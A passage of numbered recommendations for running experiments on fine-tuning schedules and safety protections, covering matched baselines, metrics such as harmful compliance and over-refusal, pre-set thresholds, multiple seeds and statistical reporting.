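3. When comparing schedules, include runs with matched summed learning rates. When testing a protection, compare it with a tuned baseline.
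4. Measure accuracy, harmful compliance, over-refusal and coherence at every rate and for the aligned model, with the same prompts, temperature and judge.
5. Fix the accuracy tolerance, the compliance limit and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before looking at the results.
6. Use at least three seeds per rate, and more if the expected effect is below about 10 points. Report every seed.
7. Give raw counts and Wilson intervals, and use separate prompts for choosing a model and for reporting its score.
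8. Show the full curves beside the usable range, the spread of compliance within it and the frontier.
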